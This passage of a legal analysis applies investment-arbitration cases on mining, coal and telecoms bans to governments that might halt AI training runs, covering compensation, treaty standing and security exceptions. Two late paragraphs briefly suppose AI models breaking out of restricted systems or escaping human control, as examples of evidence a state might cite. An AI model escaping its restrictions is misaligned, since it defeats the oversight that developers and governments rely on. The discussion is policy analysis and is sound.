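The fair treatment claim was also difficult, because NAFTA required only the minimum treatment under customary international law. Lone Pine had to show that the law was manifestly arbitrary, grossly unfair, inherently unjust or idiosyncratic. The tribunal said that in practice this meant proving "a complete disconnect" between the law and the protection of the river.

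The tribunal agreed with Lone Pine that neither of Quebec's reports had examined the stretch of river in question, but thought it reasonable for Quebec to apply what it had learned about other areas. It did not expect the government to wait for the new study or choose a milder measure. It also declined to analyse in depth whether the reports supported the ban, because that would substitute its own decision for the legislature's.

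The award gives unusual latitude to a government with thin evidence. A legislature that banned large training runs after tests on one company's model could cite it if another company objected that nobody had tested its model. The tribunal also said that ministries and legislatures deserve the same deference. German courts take a different view and ruled against Hesse after it shut the Biblis reactors without evidence of a fault there.

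### The dispute over compensation

Two of the three arbitrators decided that Quebec's refusal to compensate Lone Pine was not grossly unfair. They noted that companies had done no work in the areas covered by the cancelled permits. Quebec had also refunded part of the annual fees and let companies credit their exploration spending to other permits.

The third arbitrator, David Haigh, thought the refusal was "callous and unjust". In *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator David R. Haigh K.C* (2022), he wrote that the government had been competing with opposition parties to look virtuous and had no proper basis for denying payment. He also rejected the argument that Lone Pine had spent nothing on the river, because its work on land was a necessary step towards drilling there.

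Haigh's last point is persuasive because the tribunal had accepted that the work on land served the river permit when it treated the five permits as one investment. The majority could hardly then hold the lack of work under the river against the company. But NAFTA's standard was so demanding that the majority might have reached the same result without relying on that lack of work.

The disagreement would matter to a developer halted just before a large training run, because developers prepare for such runs with many smaller experiments. Under the majority's approach, a government could argue that the developer had not yet spent anything on the halted run. Haigh would presumably have counted the experiments too, at least if the developer could show that they were done to prepare for that run.

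### Unfair treatment without expropriation

The Canadian company Eco Oro sued Colombia over the Angostura gold and silver project. Its claim raised the question left open in the lindane case, whether police powers can excuse a near-total loss.

Eco Oro obtained its first mining permit in Colombia in 1994 and signed a new concession contract in 2007. Part of the concession lay in the Santurbán páramo, a high wetland that supplies water to about 2.5 million people. A 2010 law banned mining in páramos, but the government still had to set their boundaries. In December 2014 it published a boundary that placed more than half of Eco Oro's concession inside the páramo. The government exempted some existing projects from the ban, but Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down the exemptions in February 2016. That August the mining agency extended Eco Oro's exploration rights only for land outside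 the protected part.

In September 2021 the tribunal ruled on whether Colombia had breached its free trade agreement with Canada. IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) explains that the arbitrators considered the loss large enough to amount to indirect expropriation. But under an annex to the agreement, a non-discriminatory measure that protects the environment counts as indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances, such as when it is too severe to have been adopted in good faith.

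The tribunal's president, Juliet Blanch, and Colombia's appointee, Philippe Sands, held that the mining ban was a proper use of Colombia's police powers. Páramos recover from damage very slowly, if at all, and the ban applied to every mining company with land in Santurbán. The experts disagreed about whether the páramo included the strip where wetland turns into forest. The majority concluded that Colombia could reasonably protect the strip as well, relying on the precautionary principle, under which a state may act against a threat of serious or irreversible damage without full scientific certainty.

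A government could use this reasoning to defend a long training halt that made a foreign developer's cluster nearly worthless. That defense would be harder to make under an older treaty without such an annex.

Blanch then sided with Eco Oro's appointee, Horacio Grigera Naón, on fair treatment, and they found a breach of the minimum standard over Sands's dissent. The arbitrators were judging how Colombia had behaved while it decided what to protect, and a state with good reasons for a ban can still treat the people affected by it unfairly.

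Colombia had been inconsistent. Its environment minister announced in November 2013 that the boundary was ready, then missed several dates for publishing it. In February 2016 the president encouraged Eco Oro to apply for an environmental licence, on the same day that the Constitutional Court announced it had struck down the exemptions. The mining agency later let the company use one of its titles, but not another, to explore in what Colombia called the restoration zone.

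In 2017 the Court cancelled the boundary because the government had not properly consulted local people, and gave the government a year to draw a new one. The government asked for eight more months. Meanwhile the mining agency refused to give Eco Oro more time to submit a mining plan, even though the company could not know where it would be allowed to dig. Eco Oro gave up the concession in March 2019. There was still no new boundary when the tribunal ruled two and a half years later.

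Quebec had also changed its position abruptly. In October 2010 Normandeau told the legislature that a moratorium on shale gas was not an option, and two weeks later she extended the drilling ban to the river. But Quebec passed its law about seven months later, and the companies then knew exactly what they had lost. Both tribunals applied the customary minimum standard, so the length of the confusion in Colombia probably explains much of why the results differed.

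An AI regulator could easily repeat Colombia's mistake. It might halt all training runs above a "dangerous capability" threshold, then spend three years failing to say how it would measure capability, while the industry ministry urged developers to keep building clusters. Even if the halt were a legitimate safety measure, developers would have a good claim that the government had treated them unfairly. The government could avoid much of that risk by publishing a provisional test and extending the developers' deadlines whenever it extended its own.

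### Why the environmental exception did not help

The agreement between Canada and Colombia also has a general exception for environmental measures. It allows each state to adopt measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, provided they are not arbitrary, unjustifiably discriminatory or a disguised restriction on trade or investment. Colombia argued that the exception meant it owed nothing, even if it had otherwise breached the agreement.

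The tribunal disagreed. IISD reports that the majority read the exception as allowing a state to adopt or keep a measure, without affecting whether it must pay for the harm. The arbitrators reasoned that Canada and Colombia would have excluded compensation expressly if they had wanted to, as they had in the annex on expropriation. Under that annex, an environmental measure could occasionally be an expropriation. In 2017 a tribunal hearing another Canadian mining company's claim, against Peru, had likewise held that a similar exception did not remove the duty to compensate for expropriation.

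This interpretation gives the exception almost no effect, because it only permits a state to keep a measure that tribunals would seldom order it to drop. Canada had told the tribunal that a measure covered by the exception would not breach the agreement and that no compensation would be due. Arbitrators should have a very good reason to depart from a reading that both parties to an agreement broadly share. IISD's *Eco Oro and the twilight of policy exceptionalism* criticises the tribunal for making the exception "effectively irrelevant" in only four pages.

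The tribunal had a better argument, which hardly depended on the exception. Colombia's unfair conduct was largely delay and contradiction, and it is difficult to see how either was necessary to protect a wetland. Under that narrower reasoning, a state could still rely on the exception for the ban itself.

States that want an exception to rule out compensation for AI safety measures should therefore write that into their treaties and check which measures the exception covers. An exception for measures that protect human life would plausibly cover a halt on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not a halt ordered only for fear of theft from banks or mass unemployment.

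### A breach without damages

Eco Oro had spent about US$258 million on Angostura. It asked for about US$696 million plus interest, based on what buyers had paid for comparable mining projects, but the tribunal awarded it nothing in July 2024.

The majority, again Blanch and Sands, reasoned that the lawful mining ban had destroyed the project's value, so Colombia owed compensation only for losses caused by its unfair conduct. The majority could identify only one such loss, Eco Oro's chance to apply for an environmental licence on the rest of the concession. When the tribunal asked what this chance was worth, Eco Oro argued that valuing it separately was inappropriate and continued to claim the value of the whole project. The majority therefore had no figures to calculate an award from. It was also unsure that the lost chance had any measurable value, because Colombia might lawfully have refused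 the licence.

Grigera Naón dissented because he thought the 2014 boundary decision was itself part of the unfair treatment, so Colombia should pay for the loss it caused. The majority admitted that Colombia might be benefiting from its own failure, since a final boundary would have made it easier to estimate Eco Oro's chances of getting a licence.

Eco Oro called the award "deeply flawed", according to *Eco Oro v. Colombia* in the Cambridge International Law Journal. The company asked for a rectification, and ICSID registered the request on 30 August 2024 (Publicnow, 2024). Eco Oro had spent more than US$32 million on the arbitration, roughly five times as much as Colombia, and the tribunal left each side to pay its own lawyers.

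The outcome was harsh, but the majority was right to separate the two losses. A halted AI developer should also separate its losses from the start. If a regulator lawfully halts a training run for three months and then takes another nine to arrange a promised safety test, the developer should claim the cost of the idle cluster for those nine months as an alternative to the value of the whole model. It will need monthly accounts to prove that cost.

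Red Eagle, another company that lost its project to the páramo ban, did not even establish a breach. It claimed more than C$110 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Red Eagle v. Colombia*, but the tribunal found that it had no vested right to mine. The same reasoning could defeat a claim by a developer that had bought land and chips but was still waiting for a permit to train.

### Ten years' notice for Dutch coal plants

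The Netherlands gave most of its coal plants far more time. In 2018 the government decided to end coal-fired electricity generation, and a law followed in 2019. Climate Litigation Database's *RWE and Uniper v. the Netherlands (Ministry of Climate and Energy)* says the law was meant to help the country meet its obligations under international climate law. The newest plants could burn coal until the end of 2029, after which their owners could use another fuel, such as biomass.

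The German companies RWE and Uniper sued in The Hague, with RWE seeking €1.4 billion. They argued that the Dutch government had invited them to build the coal plants and should pay for the profits they would lose (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted taxpayers to cover bad investments.

The companies relied on their property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court* (Levashova, 2023) reports that The Hague District Court rejected all their claims in three judgments on 30 November 2022. *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out* (GAVC Law, 2022) notes that the judges quickly accepted that the law interfered with property, had a proper legal basis and served the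 general interest. They spent much longer on whether it struck a fair balance between the owners and the public.

The judges first decided that the law regulated the use of property and was not a de facto expropriation, which would have entitled the owners to compensation. Uniper would keep its site and had already announced plans to use it without coal.

The main issue was whether the companies could have foreseen the ban. The court acknowledged that Dutch governments had often supported modern coal plants, but found that this support had always come with a caveat. SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* quotes the court's conclusion that owners could foresee a ban if they did not cut emissions "very significantly" before 2020. RWE's Eemshaven plant and Uniper's MPP3 plant had not done so. The court also rejected an argument based on the companies' permits under the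 EU's emissions trading system, so complying with that system did not protect them from a stricter climate rule.

This is a demanding test for investors. A company planning a power station has to predict policy decades ahead, and it is easy to find warnings in old speeches after a ban is adopted. Still, coal's effect on the climate was well known when RWE and Uniper decided to build, and the Dutch warning was fairly specific about what the owners had to do. A vague statement that AI "must be safe" gives a developer much less to plan around.

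The Dutch government's climate commitments helped to show why it had acted. Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Denies RWE and Uniper Compensation for Closure of Coal-Fired Plants* (2022) reported that the court found the government was acting in good faith to cut emissions in line with European goals. Those goals did not require the Netherlands to close these particular plants, but the court considered the government's choice to do so proportionate.

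The transition period made the burden easier to justify because the owners could keep earning money from coal and reduce their losses. Those owners received no compensation from the government, but it agreed to pay €52.5 million for Vattenfall's Hemweg plant, also in the Netherlands, which had to stop burning coal at the end of 2019, within weeks of the law taking effect.

Governments can rarely give ten years' notice before halting a training run they consider dangerous, and the model would be obsolete by then. A shorter transition could still help, such as letting the developer finish the run under outside supervision or giving it a few months to find other customers for its cluster. If the danger is too urgent for that, the government could use the Hemweg payment as a model for a compromise, stopping the run immediately and covering some of the fixed costs.

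Both companies appealed, so the judgments may not be the last word on these arguments.

### The coal arbitrations

RWE and Uniper had also started arbitrations in 2021 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Vattenfall used against Germany. Together they claimed €2.4 billion, according to SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023).

The Netherlands asked German courts to intervene. In September 2022 a court in Cologne ruled that RWE and Uniper could not pursue their cases, as Bloomberg Law's *RWE, Uniper Can’t Sue Netherlands Over Forced Coal Exit* (2022) reported. The court relied on the same EU law objection that Germany had raised against Vattenfall. Germany's highest civil court agreed in RWE's case in July 2023, and RWE had dropped the case by early 2024.

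Uniper's claim, by contrast, ended because the German government took over the struggling company in late 2022 and asked it to withdraw. The tribunal confirmed the end of the case on 17 March 2023. By then the two arbitrations had cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million. A government that rescued an AI developer by taking it over after a halt might likewise not want it to sue a friendly state.

In 2023 Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), a Swiss company owned by the canton of Ticino, brought a claim against Germany under the same treaty. Because AET is Swiss, it does not face the EU law obstacle. It owns about 16% of a coal plant at Lünen that opened in 2013. Germany's 2020 coal law offered some plants compensation for closing early but could force newer plants to close in the 2030s without any. The case was still pending in 2025.

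A ruling on the merits would be more useful to foreign AI developers than the Dutch judgments, because it would apply an investment treaty to a phase-out with a long transition. It might also clarify how much it matters that Germany treated coal plants differently. Germany agreed to pay the owners of its lignite plants €4.35 billion, and AET can ask why its plant should get nothing. Germany can answer that a newer plant has had years of warning and more time to adapt.

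### The 2025 climate opinion

States defending climate measures gained a new argument on 23 July 2025, when the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on climate change. The judges unanimously concluded that states have duties to protect the climate under both treaties and customary law. They added that a state may break international law by failing to act against emissions, including by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them.

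The opinion does not settle whether a state must compensate investors when it fulfils these duties. A government can still use it to show that a coal or gas ban had a legitimate purpose and that investors should have expected stricter rules. The government can also ask arbitrators to interpret an investment treaty in light of the state's other obligations, an approach that Judge Sarah Cleveland supported in a separate declaration. Investors can reply by citing the Santa Elena tribunal, which said that a duty to protect the environment does not remove the duty to pay for expropriated property. Some investors may cite the opinion themselves, for example if a state cuts its support for a wind farm.

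Lawyers quickly began to discuss how to use the opinion in investment cases, but it does not appear to have been decisive in any published award. Its effect is likely to be greatest in fair treatment claims over newer projects, where tribunals already consider what the investor could foresee. It would be much less help to a government that issued contradictory instructions for years, as Colombia did, because a duty to protect the climate does not excuse that conduct.

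The judges could draw on three decades of climate treaties and on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they treated as the best available science. Governments that halt AI training cannot yet cite anything comparable. The UN's new AI panel may eventually produce reports of similar standing, but no treaty requires states to stop dangerous training runs.

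## Technology companies, security bans and who can bring a treaty claim

Before a tribunal considers whether a training halt was fair, the claimant has to show that it has the right nationality, that a treaty with an arbitration clause is in force, and that it has an investment in the territory of the state it is suing. The last requirement is harder for an AI company, which may train a model in one country, keep the weights in another and sell access everywhere. Owners of mines, power stations and resorts seldom had trouble showing where they had invested, because those assets stay in one country. A claimant that meets all three requirements will probably have to answer a national security defence.

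### What counts as an investment in the host state

A foreign-owned data centre is the easiest case. Eftekhar's *Subject-Matter Jurisdiction Issues in AI-Related Investment Treaty Cases* (2026) compares building one to a traditional infrastructure project, which tribunals readily accept as an investment. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, says that many treaties also protect leases, permits, grid-connection rights and loans. A bank that financed a halted cluster might therefore have its own claim, although some treaties exclude certain kinds of debt.

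Shares in a local AI lab usually qualify too, and many treaties protect shares held through other companies. But each claimant must meet the treaty's conditions itself, so a pension fund that put money into a protected investment fund does not automatically share the fund's protection.

Model weights are harder to classify as a protected investment, partly because tribunals look to the host state's law to decide whether the claimant owns any property. Few legal systems recognise data or algorithms as property in their own right, so a developer would probably again have to present its weights as trade secrets. Some treaties make this easier, and Eftekhar cites a 2024 treaty between Georgia and Hungary that lists trade secrets as investments. Others, such as Canada's 2025 agreement with Indonesia, have a closed list of protected assets, which makes it harder to argue that weights are covered.

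*Einarsson v. Canada*, still pending in June 2026, may provide some guidance. The claimants say that Canada expropriated their seabed data, which oil companies use in exploration, by disclosing it to others. A Canadian appeals court has already held that copyright protects the data, which should help the claimants show that they own property.

Weights that a developer keeps abroad also raise the question of where the investment is. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) describes how tribunals have disagreed on this. One held that a Canadian drug maker had not invested in the United States by preparing products in Canada for American customers. Another accepted that a Swiss inspection company had invested in the Philippines, where it had a liaison office with several employees, although it did most of the work elsewhere. Weights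 on a server in California would probably not count as an investment in another country, but a developer that also had a cluster and staff in that country could argue that the weights were part of one larger operation.

A model offered only over the internet is the weakest basis for a claim. Eftekhar thinks a tribunal might regard it as a service sold from abroad, because subscription fees take money out of the host state rather than commit assets to it. This problem matters more for a ban on sales than for a training halt, since the chips used for training are normally in the country that ordered the halt, though they may belong to someone else. Tribunals often ask whether the claimant contributed assets, took a risk and stayed for a reasonable time. A foreign owner of the chips would pass that test, but a foreign lab that had rented them from a local company for a two-month run could fail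 it.

The state might also object that the investment was illegal from the start. Eftekhar's examples are a model trained on data that the developer collected in breach of the host state's privacy law, and a company that skipped a compulsory security screening. The objection generally succeeds only if the company broke an important law when it made the investment.

### Which AI investors have a treaty

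Quinn Emanuel cites a UN count of at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. But many of the largest AI investments have no direct protection, mainly because the United States has no investment treaty with several of the countries involved.

Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates, xAI has announced a 500-megawatt facility in Saudi Arabia, and Google plans to spend $15 billion on a hub in Visakhapatnam, India. The United States does not appear to have a treaty with any of these three countries that would let an American company bring an arbitration claim. It has no such treaty with Britain either, so Google's parent company could not rely on its American nationality to bring a claim if Britain halted a training run at Google DeepMind in London.

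A developer that cannot bring a treaty claim itself may be able to bring one through a subsidiary in a third country. Britain and the Emirates have had an investment treaty since the early 1990s, so a British subsidiary that owned an Emirati data centre might be able to sue even though its American parent could not.

Whether foreign shareholders in American labs can bring a treaty claim depends partly on their home country. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the Japanese company SoftBank have invested in OpenAI, but neither the United Arab Emirates nor Japan has a treaty with the United States that provides for investor-state arbitration. Singapore and South Korea do have such agreements. The Singaporean fund GIC and the Korean company SK Telecom have bought shares in Anthropic, so they might be able to challenge an American training halt in arbitration even though Anthropic could not.

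They would still have difficulty proving a loss of their own. The United States has argued in other cases that a minority shareholder cannot claim merely because the company lost money and its shares fell. Tribunals under many other treaties have been more generous to shareholders.

An investor whose treaty has a poor arbitration clause can sometimes rely on a better one in another treaty. Many treaties contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises investors treatment no worse than the state gives investors from any other country. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court's *An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent* (2026) announced a ruling that such a clause, combined with another treaty, gave a tribunal in Stockholm jurisdiction. This would not help Microsoft in the Emirates, because an investor must already be covered by one treaty before it can rely on another.

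### Moving the company too late

A company can gain treaty protection by moving ownership of its business to a country with a suitable treaty, but only if it does so before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris's Uruguayan business already belonged to a Swiss company when Uruguay adopted the disputed tobacco rules, but the group moved ownership of its Australian business after a dispute there was foreseeable.

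The Australian government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain cigarette packs without logos or brand colours. In February 2011 the Philip Morris group transferred its Australian business to Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company. Philip Morris Asia began arbitration that November under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia.

The company said it had reorganised for other business reasons. It also argued that nobody could have been sure in February 2011 that the law would pass, because the prime minister who announced it had lost office and the new government had no majority. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* without deciding whether plain packaging was fair. It held that a dispute is foreseeable when there is a reasonable prospect that the state will adopt a measure that could lead to a claim. The new government had kept the plan,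 and the arbitrators found that the main, if not the only, purpose of the transfer was to gain treaty protection. They considered bringing a claim on that basis an abuse of rights.

Treaty planning is not an abuse in itself. Quinn Emanuel advises investors to arrange their protection when they finance a project, before relations with the government deteriorate. It is hard for AI companies to know when a dispute has become foreseeable and planning is too late. António Guterres's call for a global framework probably does not make a dispute with any particular country foreseeable. A minister's announcement of a bill to suspend large training runs probably would, and a regulator's warning letter about one model might. A developer that moved its subsidiary to Singapore the week after receiving such a letter should expect to lose its claim.

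Even an early transfer of ownership may fail to secure treaty protection if the new owner is a shell company, because some treaties let a state deny protection to a company that has no substantial business in its supposed home country.

### One satellite contract and two awards

White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* discusses two Indian cases that would help a government defend a halt on security grounds. In 2005 the Indian company Devas agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, to provide broadband and multimedia services. In February 2011 a cabinet committee decided to cancel the contract. It said the country needed the radio frequencies for defence and paramilitary forces, but also mentioned railways, other public services and social needs.

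Devas's foreign investors brought claims under different treaties. Three companies from Mauritius relied on India's treaty with that country, and Deutsche Telekom, which indirectly owned about a fifth of Devas, relied on India's treaty with Germany.

The treaty with Mauritius allowed India to take action "directed to" the protection of its essential security interests. In 2016 a majority of the *Devas* tribunal held that India did not have to prove that cancellation was the only way to protect those interests. It accepted the military's need for frequencies as a security interest, but not the needs of the railways or other civilian users. The majority attributed 60% of the cancellation to security, so India owed compensation only for the remaining 40%. David Haigh dissented on this point. In 2020 the tribunal awarded the Mauritian companies about $111 million plus interest.

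The German treaty protected security measures only "to the extent necessary". In 2017 the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected India's defence completely, because India had mixed military and civilian aims and had not shown that it needed to cancel the whole contract to meet the military ones. In 2020 the tribunal awarded Deutsche Telekom about $93 million plus interest. India has resisted paying both awards.

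The treaties' wording explains much of the difference, but the arbitrators also took different views of the same cabinet decision. The 60% figure was a rough estimate, though it made some sense for radio frequencies, which a government can divide between the military and the railways. A training run either continues or stops, so a tribunal would have to estimate how much each motive contributed to the decision. If cabinet papers gave the risk of cyberattacks, the loss of jobs and the needs of domestic AI companies as reasons for a halt, the government might have to pay part of the developer's loss under the *Devas* approach and all of it under the *Deutsche Telekom* approach.

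India's plan to use the frequencies itself helped its defence in *Devas*, although government use would strengthen the owner's claim in an American takings case.

### Who decides what security requires

An essential security clause lets a state act to protect its security despite its promises to investors. The clause's effect depends largely on whether it allows measures that are "necessary" or measures that the state "considers necessary". Under the first wording, arbitrators decide whether the measure was necessary. Lightfoot and colleagues report that tribunals have generally interpreted treaty exceptions narrowly.

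The second wording leaves the judgment to the state, so lawyers call such clauses self-judging. Arbitrators may still ask whether the state invoked the clause in good faith, which should rule out an obvious pretext. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea goes further, because a footnote requires arbitrators to find that the security exception applies once a state invokes it. If the United States ordered a training halt and invoked the exception, SK Telecom's claim would almost certainly fail, however weak the evidence of danger.

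A successful security defence can remove a state's duty to pay compensation, as it did for 60% of the loss in *Devas*. It therefore protects a state more than the environmental exception in *Eco Oro*, which the tribunal thought did not excuse Colombia from paying.

If a treaty has no security clause, a state can still rely on its police powers. It can also plead necessity under customary international law, but it must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the act did not seriously harm another essential interest. Lightfoot and colleagues call this a high hurdle, though one tribunal accepted the defence from a state in an economic crisis.

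Tribunals may also defer to a security decision when they apply a treaty's ordinary promises. White & Case cites *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020). Canada had stopped an Egyptian company from converting its shares in a Canadian mobile operator into voting shares, and the tribunal gave significant weight to Canada's judgment of its own security. A tribunal could defer in the same way to a government that stopped a foreign fund from taking control of an AI lab.

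### Huawei's claim against Sweden

*Huawei v. Sweden* is the arbitration most likely to clarify these rules. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator prohibited bidders for 5G licences from using equipment from either of two Chinese companies, Huawei or ZTE, according to Huawei's request for arbitration. Operators also had to remove Huawei equipment from existing 3G and 4G networks by 2025. Huawei alleges discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, which lists arbitrations involving the country and its investors, puts the claim at 5.2 billion kronor, or about $569 million.

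Investors could not sue a state under the 1982 treaty between China and Sweden until the two governments added that right in 2004. The Conversation's *How Chinese companies are challenging national security decisions* notes that the treaty does not explicitly let a state restrict investment on security grounds, but still expects Huawei's case to be difficult to win. An award could therefore show how far arbitrators will defer to a security decision when the treaty has no clause that requires them to.

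Huawei also argued that Sweden's ban was inconsistent with the EU's recommended measures for 5G security, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6*. A developer could similarly argue that a government had gone beyond an international recommendation on AI.

In 2023, the tribunal refused to consider Sweden's preliminary objections separately because they were too closely connected with the main dispute, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023). It held a hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 2025 as the deadline for the last submissions on costs. No award appeared to be public as of early December 2026.

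A Danish court has ordered compensation for a similar ban. In 2023 Denmark's cybersecurity agency ordered the network operator TDC NET to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*, reports that on 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen treated the order as expropriation under the Danish constitution. TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011 and in practice had to replace all of it. The court also stressed that the order was "specifically directed at TDC NET and went beyond ordinary regulation". It awarded 80 million kroner of the 195 million the company had sought.

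The TDC NET ruling is one of the best precedents for a developer that is the only company a government halts. It shows that a state may have to pay compensation even when its security concern is real. But TDC NET had to replace working equipment, while a halted developer would keep its chips. The ruling also rests on Denmark's constitution, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court would probably reject the same argument because nobody acquired the equipment.

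### Hikvision, Wingtech and Coupang

In June 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to close its Canadian business because it was concerned that Chinese law could require the company to help China's security services. By spring 2026, according to White & Case, Hikvision had challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court and threatened a claim under the investment treaty between Canada and China. That treaty excludes certain Canadian decisions on security reviews from arbitration, so Hikvision may first have to show that an order to close an existing business falls outside the exclusion.

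The Dutch government took a different approach with Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 it used a law on the availability of goods to intervene in Nexperia's management, alleging that the chipmaker had improperly transferred assets and technology out of Europe. The minister suspended the order that November, but a Dutch court had already put most of Nexperia's shares in a trust, and an interim chief executive was running the company. Wingtech has given notice of a dispute under the treaty between China and the Netherlands, and Lightfoot and colleagues put the threatened claim at $8 billion. Wingtech's loss of control over Nexperia resembles a seizure more than a halt. A government that installed its own managers at an AI lab to stop a training run would risk a similar claim.

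Coupang is an American company that makes more than 90% of its sales in South Korea. The dispute began after it disclosed a data breach in November 2025 that affected more than 33 million customer accounts. In January 2026 two of its American shareholders, Greenoaks and Altimeter, told the Korean government that they intended to bring arbitration claims. Their *KORUS Notice of Intent* (2026) accuses Korea of "discriminatory, disproportionate, and pretextual attacks" on Coupang. Three more investors gave notice in February. Investors must wait 90 days after giving notice before they can file a claim (Financial News, 2026).

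In March the first two investors withdrew their request for an American trade investigation but said they would continue with the arbitration (Lee, 2026). It is unclear whether any of the five has since filed a claim. In June Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won. By then the argument had also become political. Lee (2026), in *Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination*, reports that a US congressional committee had accused Korea of discrimination in July, and a Korean lawmaker had replied in November that the sanctions concerned Coupang's conduct and not its American ties.

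The investors will have to separate the harm that Korea caused from the harm that the breach caused. *Coupang's Korean dominance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Coupang's shares fell 50.7% between the disclosure and late September 2026, but customers and investors might have abandoned the company even if regulators had done nothing. An AI developer halted after a security incident would likewise need to show how much of its loss came from the halt and how much from customers who no longer trusted its models.

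### Would dangerous AI capabilities count?

A government could most easily justify a halt under a security clause if tests showed that the model could break into power grids or military networks, or help someone make a biological weapon. Few arbitrators would deny that protection against such attacks is an essential security interest. Fear of unemployment or foreign competition would be a much weaker justification, although a severe economic crisis might qualify.

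If the treaty requires the measure to be necessary, the developer will argue that a milder measure would have been enough, such as disconnecting the cluster from the internet or banning only the model's release. The government would need evidence that milder measures would have failed, for example that the developer's earlier models had broken out of restricted systems or that foreign hackers had already reached its servers.

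The fear that a future model might escape human control is harder to assess. Human survival is plainly an essential interest, but experts disagree about the danger. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's decision to stop work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia because of possible environmental damage. The Court said that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary had not shown this. Few governments could prove that an unfinished model would certainly cause a catastrophe, so most would do better to rely on a self-judging clause or their police powers than on the customary defence of necessity.

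A government that halted only a foreign lab might defend the unequal treatment by arguing that foreign ownership added a risk, as Canada did with Hikvision. That would be a good reason to restrict the owner's access to the weights, but it would not show that the training itself was dangerous.

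## Whether an international finding helps or hurts the state

A government that halts a training run may be unable to prove the danger by itself, and an international finding could supply some of the missing proof. Such international support has helped states show that they acted lawfully, but it has seldom spared them from paying compensation. A state can lawfully take property and still owe its full value, as Egypt and Costa Rica did. When a state only regulates, lawfulness has more bearing on whether it must pay, since a tribunal will then usually award money only if the state broke a promise in the treaty.

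### The cases side by side

The table compares the main disputes and adds two European cases on UN sanctions. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment "Bosphorus Airways" v. Ireland* (2005) concerned an aircraft that Ireland had impounded from a Turkish charter company. The European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council* (2008) concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen.

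| Case | International basis | Binding or advisory | State's own review | Outcome | Money paid to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnwell (United States) | Study of nuclear fuel cycles, which did not recommend ending reprocessing | Advisory | No finding that the plant was unsafe | No taking | None |
| German nuclear phase-out | None | Not applicable | Political reassessment, no new danger found | Closures lawful, but some losses needed a remedy | €2.43 billion from the state |
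| SPP v. Egypt | World Heritage Convention | Binding for this site only after its 1979 listing | Antiquities authority confirmed remains | Lawful expropriation | $27.7 million awarded, then a settlement |
| Santa Elena (Costa Rica) | Conservation duties | Tribunal saw no need to analyse them | Government wanted a larger park | Lawful expropriation | $16 million |
| S.D. Myers v. Canada | Basel Convention | Binding on Canada, with a choice of means | Staff mostly favoured exports | Treaty breach | C$6.9 million, including costs |
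| Chemtura v. Canada | Protocol on persistent pollutants | Called for a reassessment, not a ban | Two scientific evaluations | No breach | None |
| Philip Morris v. Uruguay | Tobacco convention and guidelines | Convention binding, guidelines advisory | Few written records | No breach | None |
| Lone Pine v. Canada | None | Not applicable | Reports on other areas | No breach | None |
| Eco Oro v. Colombia | General environmental commitments | No duty to ban this mine | Disputed wetland boundary | Unfair treatment, no expropriation | None |
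| Bosphorus v. Ireland | UN sanctions and a European regulation | Binding | Officials and courts asked whether the rules applied | No violation | None |
| Kadi v. Council | UN sanctions list | Binding | EU disclosed no evidence | Freeze annulled for Kadi | Legal costs only |

Egypt, Costa Rica and Canada all cited international agreements and had to pay, while Canada owed no damages when Quebec cancelled gas permits without the support of such an agreement. These are disputes that lawyers happen to cite, so the number of wins on each side means little. But the payments are easy to explain without the agreements. Egypt and Costa Rica took property, Canada protected its own waste companies, and Germany broke off a transition it had promised the utilities.

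In most of these cases, no international body had examined the investor's own project before the state acted. If an international body tested a particular AI model and found a dangerous capability, its finding would therefore give a government better evidence than Uruguay or Quebec had, but a general report on frontier AI would not.

### What a finding can do for a government

An international finding can help show that the government had a genuine reason for the halt. Uruguay's tobacco law cited the WHO convention before any dispute arose. Egypt nominated the pyramids for the World Heritage list only after it cancelled the resort, so the tribunal looked mainly to an earlier decree for proof of good faith. A government should therefore name the finding in the halt order. If its lawyers first mention the finding during the arbitration, the developer will say it played no part in the decision.

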